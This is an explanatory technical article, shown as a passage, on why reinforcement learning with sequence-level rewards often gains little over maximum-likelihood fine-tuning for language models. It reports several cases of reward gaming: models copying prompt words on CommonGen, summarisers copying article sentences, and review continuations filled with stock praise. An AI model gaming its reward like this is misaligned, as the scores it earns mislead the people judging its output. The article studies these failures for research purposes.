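# Why reinforcement learning on sequence-level metrics often underperforms maximum likelihood for pre-trained language models

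## Training on reference text and training on scores

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, and it writes by repeatedly picking a token and appending it. Developers first train the model on a large body of general text, then train it further to make it good at one task, such as summarising news articles or translating German. The two main methods for this further training are maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) and reinforcement learning (RL). In MLE, developers collect human-written answers and raise the probability the model gives to them. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the model has already been trained on general text. In RL, developers let the model write its own answers, score each one, and make the high-scoring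 answers more probable.

In many published comparisons on summarization and translation, RL on a sequence-level score did worse than MLE or improved on it by only a fraction of a point. These results are surprising because RL trains directly on the kind of automatic score often used to judge a whole summary or translation, and because RL is now a routine stage in training large language models. The difference in what RL and MLE compute helps explain why RL is widely used despite these results.

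### Maximum likelihood

Write $x$ for the input (an article, say), $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an output of $T$ tokens, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the input and on the tokens before it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Models that work this way are called autoregressive. MLE takes a reference output $y^*$ that a person wrote and minimises its negative log-probability, which turns the product into a sum:

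$$L_{\text{MLE}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gives its six words probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The product is 0.0008 and the loss is 7.13, of which "cat" contributes 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters to raise these six probabilities. Many papers report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Here it is about 3.3, roughly as if the model were choosing among three or four equally likely words at each step.

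The prefix $y^*_{<t}$ in the formula comes from the reference, even when the model would have written something different. For example, when the model predicts the word after "the cat sat", those three words come from text a person wrote.

### Scoring a finished text

A sequence-level metric gives a whole output a single score. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, is a family of metrics that measure how much of the reference reappears in the output. Suppose the reference is again "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "the cat lay on the mat". ROUGE-1 counts single words. Five of the reference's six words reappear, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Three of the reference's five pairs reappear ("the cat", "on the" and "the mat"), so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The two missing pairs, "cat sat" and "sat on", both contain the changed word. Papers usually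 multiply these scores by 100, so a "point" is 0.01.

BLEU is the standard older metric for translation, and it runs in the other direction: it starts from the word sequences in the output and asks what share of them occur in the reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), had to block two cheap tricks. An output consisting of "the" seven times would score 7/7 against "the cat is on the mat", so they let each reference word count only as often as it occurs there, which cuts the score to 2/7. A very short output can also have perfect precision, so they added a brevity penalty, $BP$, equal to $e^{1 - r/c}$ when the output's length $c$ falls short of the reference length $r$, and to 1 otherwise. With $p_n$ for the clipped precision on sequences of $n$ words, the usual form is

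$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big)$$

In the cat-on-the-mat example, the four precisions are 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 0/3. The different verb leaves no matching run of four words, and because BLEU uses the geometric mean of the precisions, this decent sentence scores zero. Papineni and colleagues knew about this but were not worried, because they designed BLEU for whole test corpora, where a zero precision almost never occurs. RL requires a score for each output, so researchers who train on BLEU generally use a sentence-level variant in which one zero precision doesn't make the whole score zero.

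### Expected reward and the policy gradient

Neither metric has a useful derivative. If a parameter changes by a tiny amount, the model's most likely output usually stays the same string with the same score. If it changes a little more, one word flips and the score jumps. RL avoids the problem by maximising an average instead. Let $r(y)$ be the reward, for instance the ROUGE-2 of output $y$. The expected reward is

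$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(y)] = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

The rewards in this sum are fixed numbers, and the probabilities in front of them vary smoothly with $\theta$, so $J$ has a gradient. Nobody can compute it by adding up the terms, though. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, the sizes that Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave as typical, the sum has between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$ terms. The way out is the identity $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$:

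$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last expression is again an average over the model's own outputs, and sampling can estimate an average. One draws a few outputs (rollouts), scores them, and uses

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y^{(i)}) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(y^{(i)}_t \mid y^{(i)}_{<t}, x\big)$$

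This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. In RL, the model is called the "policy" and each token it picks is an "action". *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) points out that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Any single estimate may still be far off.

The REINFORCE gradient resembles the MLE gradient. MLE raises the log-probability of each token in the reference, while REINFORCE does this for each token in a text the model samples and weights the update by the text's score. Ranzato and colleagues describe the sampled word as a surrogate target that takes the place of the reference word. If the sample is "the cat lay on the mat" and the reward is ROUGE-2, all six tokens get a weight of 0.6, including "lay".

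That example also exposes a nuisance. ROUGE is never negative, so REINFORCE in this form pushes up nearly everything it samples, good or mediocre, and the better outputs pull ahead only because their push is larger. The remedy is a baseline: a value $b$ subtracted from the reward, so that the multiplier becomes $r(y) - b$. Suppose the model's samples for this input average 0.7. The cat sentence now carries a weight of −0.1, and the update makes it less likely. Had the average been 0.4, the weight would be +0.2. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient alone, because

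$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the variance of the update but not its expected value. The baseline can be an average of recent rewards, though Ranzato and colleagues instead trained a small linear regression to predict the reward from the network's internal state. Unfortunately, the same property makes the expected update zero if every output earns the same reward.

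Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is a common refinement in later work. It updates the model several times on each batch of samples, weighting each action by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that drew the sample. PPO clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1, which removes the incentive to move far from the sampling model based on one batch.

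The other refinement is the KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from a fixed earlier model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 with PPO on the modified reward

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the fixed one, and $\beta$ sets the price. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output that has become twenty times more likely than it was under $\rho$ loses 0.3 of its reward. On average the deduction equals $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it for several reasons. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps them in the region where the reward is trustworthy. In their tasks about writing style, human raters judged only the style, and the penalty was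 what kept the text coherent. It also changes what RL is aiming for. The best possible model under this reward is proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, a reweighted copy of the earlier model, so a good text that $\rho$ almost never produces can remain rare even at the optimum.

### Why researchers expected reinforcement learning to win

Ranzato and colleagues gave two reasons for training at the level of the sequence, and papers have repeated them ever since.

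One problem with maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) is exposure bias. During training the model predicts each token from a prefix written by a person, but during generation the prefix is its own earlier output, including any mistakes. After a mistake, the model is continuing a kind of text that was absent from its training, so its next prediction is less reliable and errors accumulate. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, found signs of this in a question-writing model trained by MLE. Human ratings fell for questions longer than 14 words, although the loss stayed roughly constant along the sentence when the prefix came from the reference. The model was a fairly small network with no general pre-training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger models.

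One fix that takes less compute than RL is to mix the model's own words into the training prefixes while keeping the reference as the target, but the target may then not fit the prefix. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a reference that reads "I took a long walk" and a model that has so far written "I took a walk". The target for the fifth word is still "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice. RL avoids this problem because it scores the text the model actually wrote.

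The remaining reason is a mismatch between the loss and the evaluation. The MLE loss depends only on the probability of the reference. If the model gives the reference a probability of 0.0008, the loss is 7.13 whether the other 0.9992 goes to sentences like "the cat lay on the mat" or to gibberish, even though expected ROUGE is very different in the two cases. Pang and He describe this as a difference between recall and precision. MLE trains the model to put some probability on everything people write (high recall), while evaluation measures whether everything the model writes is good (high precision). A model that could match human text exactly would achieve both, but real models fall short, and those trained with MLE tend to put probability on poor text as well.

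RL addresses both complaints because it trains on the model's own prefixes and on the evaluation score. By this argument, it should beat MLE fairly comfortably, at least on the metric it trains on.

### The claim, and three ways to read it

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) state the contrary finding most bluntly in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, where they write that "most RL approaches often underperform MLE especially with a pre-trained base model". This sentence is better read as a summary of the field's experience than as an experimental result. It appears without a citation in a related-work appendix, in a paper about how to select outputs at generation time. The RL methods listed just before it date from 2016 to 2018, before fine-tuning large general language models became common practice. Pang and He had written something very similar three years earlier, but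 only about methods whose reward comes from a second network trained to tell good text from bad. Ji and colleagues also hedge twice ("most", "often") and name exceptions, including RL on rewards learned from human judgments.

In this literature, "underperform" also refers to at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not be relevant to another.

**RL alone scores below SFT.** On the most literal reading, if one copy of a pre-trained base is trained on reference texts and another only on rewards, the copy trained on rewards ends up worse. Older failures of pure RL don't settle whether this is true, because those attempts began from random parameters. Ranzato and colleagues could never get pure REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time, and *RL in NMT*, a blog post from a Heidelberg University research group, reports that nobody had yet managed to train a neural translation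 system from scratch with RL only. A model with random parameters produces noise, so almost nothing it samples earns a reward, whereas a pre-trained base already writes fluent text.

**RL after SFT gains little.** Nearly everyone who uses RL on text runs supervised training first, which is called a warm start. RL usually raises the model's score somewhat, so "underperform" is a loose term for a gain that is small for the effort. Choshen and colleagues improved a German–English translation system from 30.31 to 30.73 BLEU. Ranzato and colleagues did better with MIXER, a method that moves gradually from MLE to REINFORCE, though their networks were small by later standards. The Heidelberg post suggests that results vary because gains tend to be large when the comparison model was not tuned for the test domain or when RL is combined with MLE, and smaller when the supervised model is well tuned.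 Pang and He suspect that the warm start itself limits the gains, since it biases the parameters towards the MLE solution.

When RL raises the metric but people do not find the text better, the training has worked and the metric is at fault. Rewards built on human ratings can have the same problem. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on such ratings and got models that mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred these summaries to those from supervised models and even to human-written reference summaries, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

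These claims need different explanations. If RL alone falls short, or adds little after SFT, something is probably obstructing the optimisation, such as too few rewarded samples, noisy gradients, or a model that keeps sampling the same few outputs. If the score rises but readers see no improvement, a better optimiser would only make the problem worse. A paper that reports only ROUGE cannot reveal this second problem.

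### What "pre-trained" refers to

The phrase "pre-trained base model" is also ambiguous, because the literature uses "pre-trained" in two senses. Ziegler and colleagues use it for a general language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, which was trained on web pages with no particular task in view. Ji and colleagues use it in the same sense. In machine translation it commonly means a system already trained with MLE on the task itself. The "pretrained" Transformer of Choshen and colleagues had learned from a standard collection of sentences paired with their translations, and the Heidelberg post uses the term "supervised pre-training" for a stage before RL. Pang and He use both senses, writing of pre-trained BART (a general model) and also of pre-training a model with MLE before fine-tuning it by policy gradient. It is safer to call the general model a pre-trained base and the task-trained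 one a supervised checkpoint.

What a comparison between RL and MLE shows depends on where RL starts. If it starts from a supervised checkpoint, the model has already learned from the reference texts, so the result measures what rewards add to MLE. Starting from a pre-trained base that hasn't been trained on those texts tests whether rewards can replace MLE. Choshen and colleagues conclude that RL is likely to help only where the "pre-trained" parameters are already close to yielding the correct translation. "Pre-trained" here refers to a translation system that had finished its supervised training, not a general language model like GPT-2, so their finding is about the difficulty of improving on MLE from that point.

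## Direct comparisons of the two methods

For each of seven tasks, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, trained separate copies of the same pre-trained model with SFT, with RL, and with SFT followed by RL. Human raters also judged the outputs on five of the tasks. The results are therefore relevant to all three readings of the claim.

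### The GRUE benchmark

The seven tasks make up a benchmark called GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation). Each task comes with a set of automatic scores that can serve as rewards. Ramamurthy and colleagues released GRUE with RL4LMs, an open-source library for running PPO and similar algorithms on public language models. They used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters as the base model for film reviews, and T5-base, a 220-million-parameter text-to-text model, for the other six tasks.

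| Task | The model writes | RL beats SFT (metrics) | RL beats SFT (raters) | SFT+RL beats SFT (metrics) | SFT+RL beats SFT (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | a positive continuation of a film review | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CommonGen | a sentence using a given set of words | no | no | yes | no |
| CNN/Daily Mail | a summary of a news article | no | no | yes | yes |
| ToTTo | a description of highlighted table cells | no | no | yes | yes |
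| WMT-16 | a German translation of English text | no | not rated | yes | not rated |
| NarrativeQA | an answer to a question about a story | no | not rated | yes | not rated |
| DailyDialog | the next turn of a conversation | yes | yes | no | no |

In each RL run, the researchers trained the model on a single metric and then scored it on all the metrics for that task. They repeated this with different rewards and random seeds and averaged the results. Averaging penalises a model that inflates one metric at the expense of the others. It could also hide that a model did better on the metric it was trained on and worse on the others, so the individual scores matter too.

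For RL, the researchers used PPO and their own variant of it, NLPO (Natural Language Policy Optimization). They suspected that large vocabularies (32,000 tokens for T5 and 50,000 for GPT-2) make training unstable, so NLPO uses a mask to limit which tokens the model can choose. It keeps an older copy of the model and updates it every few iterations. At each position, it finds the smallest set of the older copy's most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to more than $p$, usually 0.9. It then sets the current model's probability for every other token to zero before sampling.

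Suppose that after "the cat sat on the", the older copy gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.3 and "sofa" 0.12, and spreads the remaining 0.08 over thousands of tokens. The top three add up to 0.92, so the mask limits the model in training to those tokens. This keeps it from sampling poor tokens, provided the older copy is somewhat competent at the task. If it isn't, the mask removes the wrong tokens, as Ramamurthy and colleagues point out.

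In the paper's summary, NLPO after SFT beats PPO after SFT on all seven tasks, but some of the margins are tiny. On film reviews, PPO after SFT scored slightly higher on sentiment (0.626 against 0.620), while NLPO was slightly more fluent. On CommonGen, where the gaps were largest, the choice between SFT and RL mattered far more than NLPO's mask.

### RL in place of supervised training

RL without SFT scored higher than SFT on automatic metrics for film reviews and dialogue, and lower on the other five tasks. Most of the metrics for those five tasks compare the output with a reference. SFT trains on every word of the reference, while RL receives a single score for how closely its sample matches. For film reviews and dialogue, a classifier supplies at least part of the score, and SFT never trains on the classifier's judgments.

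In the film-review task, GPT-2 receives up to 64 tokens of a review and writes 48 more, which should be positive whatever the tone of the opening. The reward comes from a sentiment classifier that scores text between 0 and 1. GPT-2 averaged 0.489 before training on the task. SFT on about 10,000 positive reviews raised this to 0.539, and PPO raised it to 0.602. Forty-eight tokens of a positive review can easily be plot summary, so imitating positive reviews is an indirect way to learn the task. PPO still reached 0.598 when the reward classifier had trained on only 2,000 labelled reviews, a fifth as many as SFT used.

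PPO also needed little training. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained it for 64,000 steps on this task, which is only about 1,300 completed continuations if a step is one token, as in their formal description of the problem. SFT used ten passes over its reviews.

On CommonGen, by contrast, SFT scored much higher than PPO, even on the metrics PPO used as rewards. T5's score on METEOR, an overlap metric that also gives credit for word stems and synonyms, was 20.3 before training, 22.0 after PPO with METEOR as the reward, and 32.1 after SFT. On CIDEr, an overlap metric that gives rarer word sequences more weight, T5 scored 6.9 after PPO with CIDEr as the reward and 16.4 after SFT. Averaging over metrics therefore can't explain why PPO did worse.

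The outputs show fairly clearly that the RL models failed because they learned to repeat the words in the prompt. Copying earns reward because the required words usually appear in the reference as well. The researchers subtracted 1 from the reward when an output shared word sequences with the prompt, but the models still earned reward without writing sensible sentences. The untrained T5 probably copied in much the same way, since its outputs covered 91% of the required words but scored only 1.6 on ROUGE-2, which means they contained almost none of the reference's word pairs.

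The KL penalty made this worse because its fixed model was T5 before fine-tuning, which could not do the task. The penalty therefore weighed heavily against good sentences that this model almost never generates. Ramamurthy and colleagues saw the same copying on ToTTo. It largely went away when they started from a supervised checkpoint and also used that checkpoint as the fixed model. Because they made both changes together, these runs don't show how much each one reduced the copying.

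It is safest to count summarisation as unresolved, because the paper's text and summary table seem to disagree. In the text, RL "tends to perform better" than SFT, but in the table it loses both on metrics and with raters. The researchers based the table on statistical tests, so RL may have had a higher average without a significant lead. T5 is also an unusual base model for summarisation and English–German translation, because its developers included labelled examples of both tasks in its pre-training. RL "alone" therefore started from a model that had already seen supervised examples, which may be why neither task needed a warm start.

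Comparisons on more recent models use different rewards, so they test RL against SFT in general more than they test the claim about overlap metrics. Many use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that samples several outputs for each input and uses their average reward as the baseline. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) compares GRPO with SFT in translation. Both methods used the same source sentences, but SFT trained on reference translations, while GRPO used a reward that doesn't require them. The two methods performed similarly with similar amounts of compute. When SFT trained for three full passes over the data, it outperformed GRPO on Swahili, Turkish, Japanese, Yoruba and both Chinese variants.

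The largest gap was on Arabic, where SFT gained 1.27 points and GRPO gained 0.10 on chrF++, a metric that counts the runs of characters and words a translation shares with a reference. On Japanese, the two methods had nearly identical chrF++ scores, but GRPO gained 0.018 on COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations, while SFT gained 0.006. RL without references can apparently come close to SFT with them, and an overlap metric like chrF++ may understate how well RL did.

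*A First-Order Logic-Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF* (2025) trained Qwen3 using RL with a reward built on formal logic, and this beat SFT at translating between German and English in both directions. However, SFT's performance began to deteriorate after the first of its five passes over the data, so the size of RL's advantage depends on which SFT checkpoint one uses. *RLSR* (2025) also reports that RL beat SFT, in this case at following instructions. *BLEUBERI* (2025) also studies instruction following, but it is closer to the original claim because its reward is BLEU itself.

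### RL after supervised training

GRUE's results are much more favorable to RL as a second stage. On six of the seven tasks, SFT followed by RL scored higher than SFT alone. On ToTTo, the 220-million-parameter T5 trained with SFT and then NLPO topped the public leaderboard, above supervised models with 3 billion parameters or more. Dialogue was the exception, which Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute to the supervised model being a poor starting point.

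Three earlier studies put sizes on the gain. In all of them the reward came from the same references that MLE trained on.

Ranzato and colleagues introduced MIXER in 2015, using small recurrent networks with no general pre-training. Their headline-generation model had 128 hidden units. MIXER first trains with MLE alone, then uses REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each sequence and MLE for the rest. The REINFORCE portion grows by the same number of words at each stage until it covers the whole sequence. The researchers searched over a grid of settings to find a schedule that worked.

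Wu, Tian and colleagues (*A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, 2018) used Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and much more data, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for English–German and 24 million for Chinese and English. These models had no general pre-training either. The researchers trained them first with MLE and then with REINFORCE on a sentence-level version of BLEU, and reported scores averaged over at least five runs.

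*ReGen* (Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues, 2021) trained T5-large, a pre-trained model with 770 million parameters, to turn a knowledge graph (a list of facts such as "Paris, capital of, France") into text and to recover the graph from text. After SFT, it used self-critical training, a form of REINFORCE in which the baseline is the reward of the model's greedy output. This is the text the model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. A sample with the same reward as the greedy output therefore contributes nothing to the update.

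| Study | Task and metric | MLE | RL after MLE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.0 | 16.2 | +3.2 |
| Ranzato and colleagues | German–English translation, BLEU | 17.7 | 20.7 | +3.0 |
| Ranzato and colleagues | image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 29.2 | +1.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | English to German, BLEU | 27.0 | 27.5 | +0.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | English to Chinese, BLEU | 34.1 | 34.6 | +0.5 |
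| Wu and colleagues | Chinese to English, BLEU | 24.3 | 25.0 | +0.8 |
| Dognin and colleagues | WebNLG, graph to text, BLEU | 54.3 | 55.3 | +1.0 |
| Dognin and colleagues | WebNLG, text to graph, F1 | 72.3 | 72.0 | −0.3 |
| Dognin and colleagues | TEKGEN, graph to text, BLEU | 24.1 | 26.2 | +2.1 |
| Dognin and colleagues | TEKGEN, text to graph, F1 | 61.9 | 62.3 | +0.4 |

WebNLG and TEKGEN are datasets that pair graphs with texts. F1 combines the share of generated facts that are correct with the share of true facts recovered.

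MIXER's large gains are not all due to the reward. Ranzato and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy for exposure bias, which mixes words the model generated into the training prefixes. On translation, this alone reached 20.1 BLEU, about four fifths of MIXER's improvement. On headlines, it lowered ROUGE to 12.2, so MIXER's gain there probably did come from training on ROUGE.

For the Transformers, REINFORCE alone added between 0.2 and 0.4 BLEU to the supervised checkpoint. The larger changes in the table come from training on a weighted sum of the two objectives:

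$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{MLE}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{RL}}$$

Both terms here are maximised, and of the values Wu and colleagues tried, from 0 to 0.9, $\alpha = 0.3$ worked best. They did not try 1, which would have continued MLE for the same time at the same learning rate, so some of the gain might come from extra training rather than RL. Extra data helped more than RL did. Adding millions of monolingual Chinese and English sentences, each paired with a machine translation, raised MLE from 24.3 to 26.1 BLEU on Chinese to English. RL added another 0.6 on top of that, so it still helped after the model had improved.

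Dognin and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that RL on an overlap metric can improve a pre-trained model after SFT. In graph-to-text generation on WebNLG, RL raised the average BLEU over three random seeds by 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.7 both before and after RL. The gain on the much larger TEKGEN dataset was twice as big. But when the task was to recover graphs from text, the model never overtook its supervised starting point on WebNLG. On TEKGEN it gained 0.4 on the test set but lost 0.7 on the validation set, which looks like noise. The researchers suspect that the reward was too rigid because it gave credit for a fact only if it matched exactly.

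Their results with the smaller T5-base suggest that more supervised training can reduce the gain from RL. RL added 0.9 BLEU to a checkpoint trained for 5 passes over the data, but only 0.3 to a slightly better checkpoint trained for 11. The run that started from the 5-pass checkpoint also ended with the higher score (53.1 against 52.7). This fits Pang and He's suspicion about warm starts, although gaps this small are within the variation between seeds.

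On CommonGen, combining supervised training with PPO gave only a small improvement over supervised training alone. PPO on METEOR raised the supervised model's METEOR score from 32.1 to 32.7. PPO on CIDEr lowered CIDEr from 16.4 to 15.5 on the test set, and PPO on SPICE, a metric that compares the objects and relations two sentences describe, lowered SPICE from 29.9 to 28.8. The most consistent benefit was in coverage, the share of required words that the sentences included, which rose from 94.5% to between 96% and 98%.

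### Sensitivity to training settings

RL needs more careful tuning than these averages suggest. With T5-large on WebNLG, Dognin and colleagues' best single supervised run scored 55.3 BLEU. RL from that model reached 55.8 with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and BLEU as the reward. Doubling the learning rate lowered the score to 54.4, below SFT, and training collapsed at a rate of $10^{-4}$. The choice of reward also affected BLEU, which was 56.3 with METEOR as the reward and 54.7 with one mixture of METEOR and BLEU. The researchers report this comparison of rewards on the test set, so the headline result is a little optimistic if they used it to choose METEOR.

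In translation, the results of RL depended on the sampling method. Wu and colleagues gained only 0.02 to 0.18 BLEU from RL when they trained on the outputs of beam search, a procedure that keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step. Random sampling from the model's distribution worked better, presumably because beam search returns near-copies of one translation. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that their translation model earned high rewards in training but scored poorly at test time if the sampling method differed between the two.

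The GRUE experiments also tested how to spread a reward over the tokens of a text. Most work on language models gives every token the full reward. GRUE's standard set-up uses a discount factor $\gamma$, so that a token $k$ places before the end gets a share of $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 48 tokens, the first token gets about 9% of the final reward. On film reviews, raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 1 improved PPO's sentiment score from 0.605 to 0.651 but worsened perplexity, the benchmark's measure of fluency, from 33.5 to 41.0. With NLPO, sentiment fell slightly and perplexity rose from 32.7 to 43.7. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a much stronger discount, NLPO scored no better on sentiment than the model before RL training. The paper's text gives the standard $\gamma$ as 0.95, but its lists of settings give 0.99, which would raise the first token's share to 62%.

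The RL training loss often diverged with dropout, a routine technique in supervised training that switches off random parts of the network at each step. A likely reason is that dropout randomly changes the probability ratio in PPO, even when the parameters are the same. A researcher who reuses a standard supervised configuration could easily conclude that RL doesn't work.

### Scores and human ratings

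People did not always prefer the text that scored higher. Across the five GRUE tasks with human ratings, raters ranked SFT followed by NLPO highest, but SFT followed by PPO did no better than SFT alone. On two of the five tasks, raters preferred SFT alone to SFT followed by PPO, even though the PPO version scored higher on the metrics. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit the metrics in ways that only people noticed.

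Even RL's clearest win looks weaker in the detailed ratings. Raters scored the sentiment of film-review continuations at 3.43 for SFT, 3.58 for PPO and 3.61 for NLPO, and neither difference from SFT was statistically significant ($p = 0.59$ and $0.40$). Only the RL models trained without a KL penalty, which scored about 4.4, beat SFT significantly. Those models produced stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of the context, and raters scored their coherence at 3.16, against 3.51 for SFT. The "yes" for raters on this task therefore seems to come from models that no longer continued the review they were given.

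RL after SFT fared better, at 3.64 with PPO and 3.73 with NLPO, and the paper reports a $p$-value of 0.001 for each gain over SFT. These $p$-values are somewhat suspect because the same analysis reports 0.001 for a difference of 0.06 but 0.591 for a difference of 0.15, although raters judged the same number of samples from each model. The raters also agreed only weakly with each other.

A gain on one automatic metric can even come with a loss on a similar one. BLEU and ROUGE both count word sequences shared with the same reference. In the headline-generation experiment of Ranzato and colleagues, the MLE model scored 8.2 BLEU. MIXER raised this to 9.3 when trained on BLEU, but lowered it to 5.8 when trained on ROUGE. A large gain on the training metric is therefore weak evidence of a better headline.

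Ramamurthy and colleagues replaced the metric with a learned reward on CommonGen. They asked people to choose the sentence they preferred from each of 417 pairs, trained a T5 model with 11 billion parameters to predict the choices, and used its predictions as the reward for RL after SFT. In a new round of comparisons, people preferred the resulting sentences 682 times (54%) and those from a model trained to maximize METEOR 587 times. The improvement is small but statistically reliable.

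## How expected reward and log-likelihood weigh hard examples

On CommonGen, a model trained with PPO to maximize METEOR scored ten points lower on that metric than one trained with SFT. One possible explanation for results like this is that maximum likelihood gives far more weight to inputs the model usually gets wrong, which hardly affect RL. This is easiest to see when the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, as with a maths problem that has a known answer.

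### The two gradients

Let $p$ be the pass rate for an input, the probability that one sampled output is correct. With a right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward is $1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = p$, so RL follows $\nabla p$. Maximum likelihood maximises $\log p$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

For a single input, the two gradients point the same way, and the factor $1/p$ only changes the step size. With many inputs, this factor changes the direction of the combined update, because it multiplies the gradient by 1,000 for an input with a pass rate of 0.001 but only by 2 for one with a pass rate of 0.5.

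Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) point out in *From Language to Programs* that RL maximises the sum of the success probabilities over the training examples, while maximum likelihood maximises their product. If two problems have pass rates of 0.5 and 0.001, raising the second to 0.002 increases the sum by 0.2% but doubles the product. Doubling the product by improving on the first problem instead would require the model to solve it every time.

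The size of $\nabla p$ also depends on $p$. Suppose the pass rate is the sigmoid of one adjustable score $s$, so $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Then $dp/ds = p(1-p)$ and $d\log p/ds = 1-p$.

| Pass rate | Reward gradient, $p(1-p)$ | Likelihood gradient, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

When the model's probability $p$ of the correct output is 0.001, the reward gradient is 250 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$, while the likelihood gradient is twice as large. Raising the logit $s$ by 1 takes $p$ from 0.001 to 0.0027, which adds less than 0.002 to the expected reward but almost 1 to the log-likelihood. RL therefore learns mostly from inputs of medium difficulty, and it can take very long to start improving if the pass rate is low on all inputs at the start. Both gradients are small on inputs the model has already solved.

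### Being correct and matching the reference

The "likelihood" in this comparison is the probability of being correct, which adds up the probabilities of all correct outputs:

$$p(x) = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

SFT maximises the log-probability of one reference text, $\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. Suppose the question is "What is 15% of 80?" One solution multiplies 0.15 by 80. Another takes 10%, which is 8, and adds half of that. The model's probability of answering correctly goes up if either solution becomes more probable. SFT on the first solution makes that text more probable, but it can make the second less probable, since the probabilities of all texts sum to 1.

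The two likelihoods coincide if only the exact reference counts as correct. In that case

$$\nabla p = p_\theta(y^* \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

so the RL gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by the probability of the reference. For "the cat sat on the mat", with its probability of 0.0008, RL on exact matches would train on the reference 1,250 times more weakly than SFT does.

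Overlap metrics give partial credit, so the expected reward is rarely so close to zero. Maximising the logarithm of expected ROUGE would weight each input by one over its expected ROUGE. For values between 0.1 and 0.5, the weights would range from 2 to 10, a much smaller difference than between 2 and 1,000. The weighting of hard examples should therefore matter less for ROUGE or METEOR than for right-or-wrong rewards. Copying the prompt better explains PPO's failure on CommonGen. The weighting is probably not the main reason, because T5 already averaged about 0.20 on METEOR before training.

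### MaxRL: approximating likelihood by sampling

Most problems have far too many correct solutions to list, so nobody can compute $\log p$ directly. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, approximate it with samples, in a method they call MaxRL. It builds on pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct, which equals $1-(1-p)^k$. The Taylor series of the logarithm around $p = 1$ is

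$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

and $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that all $k$ samples fail, or one minus pass@$k$. Taking the gradient of both sides gives

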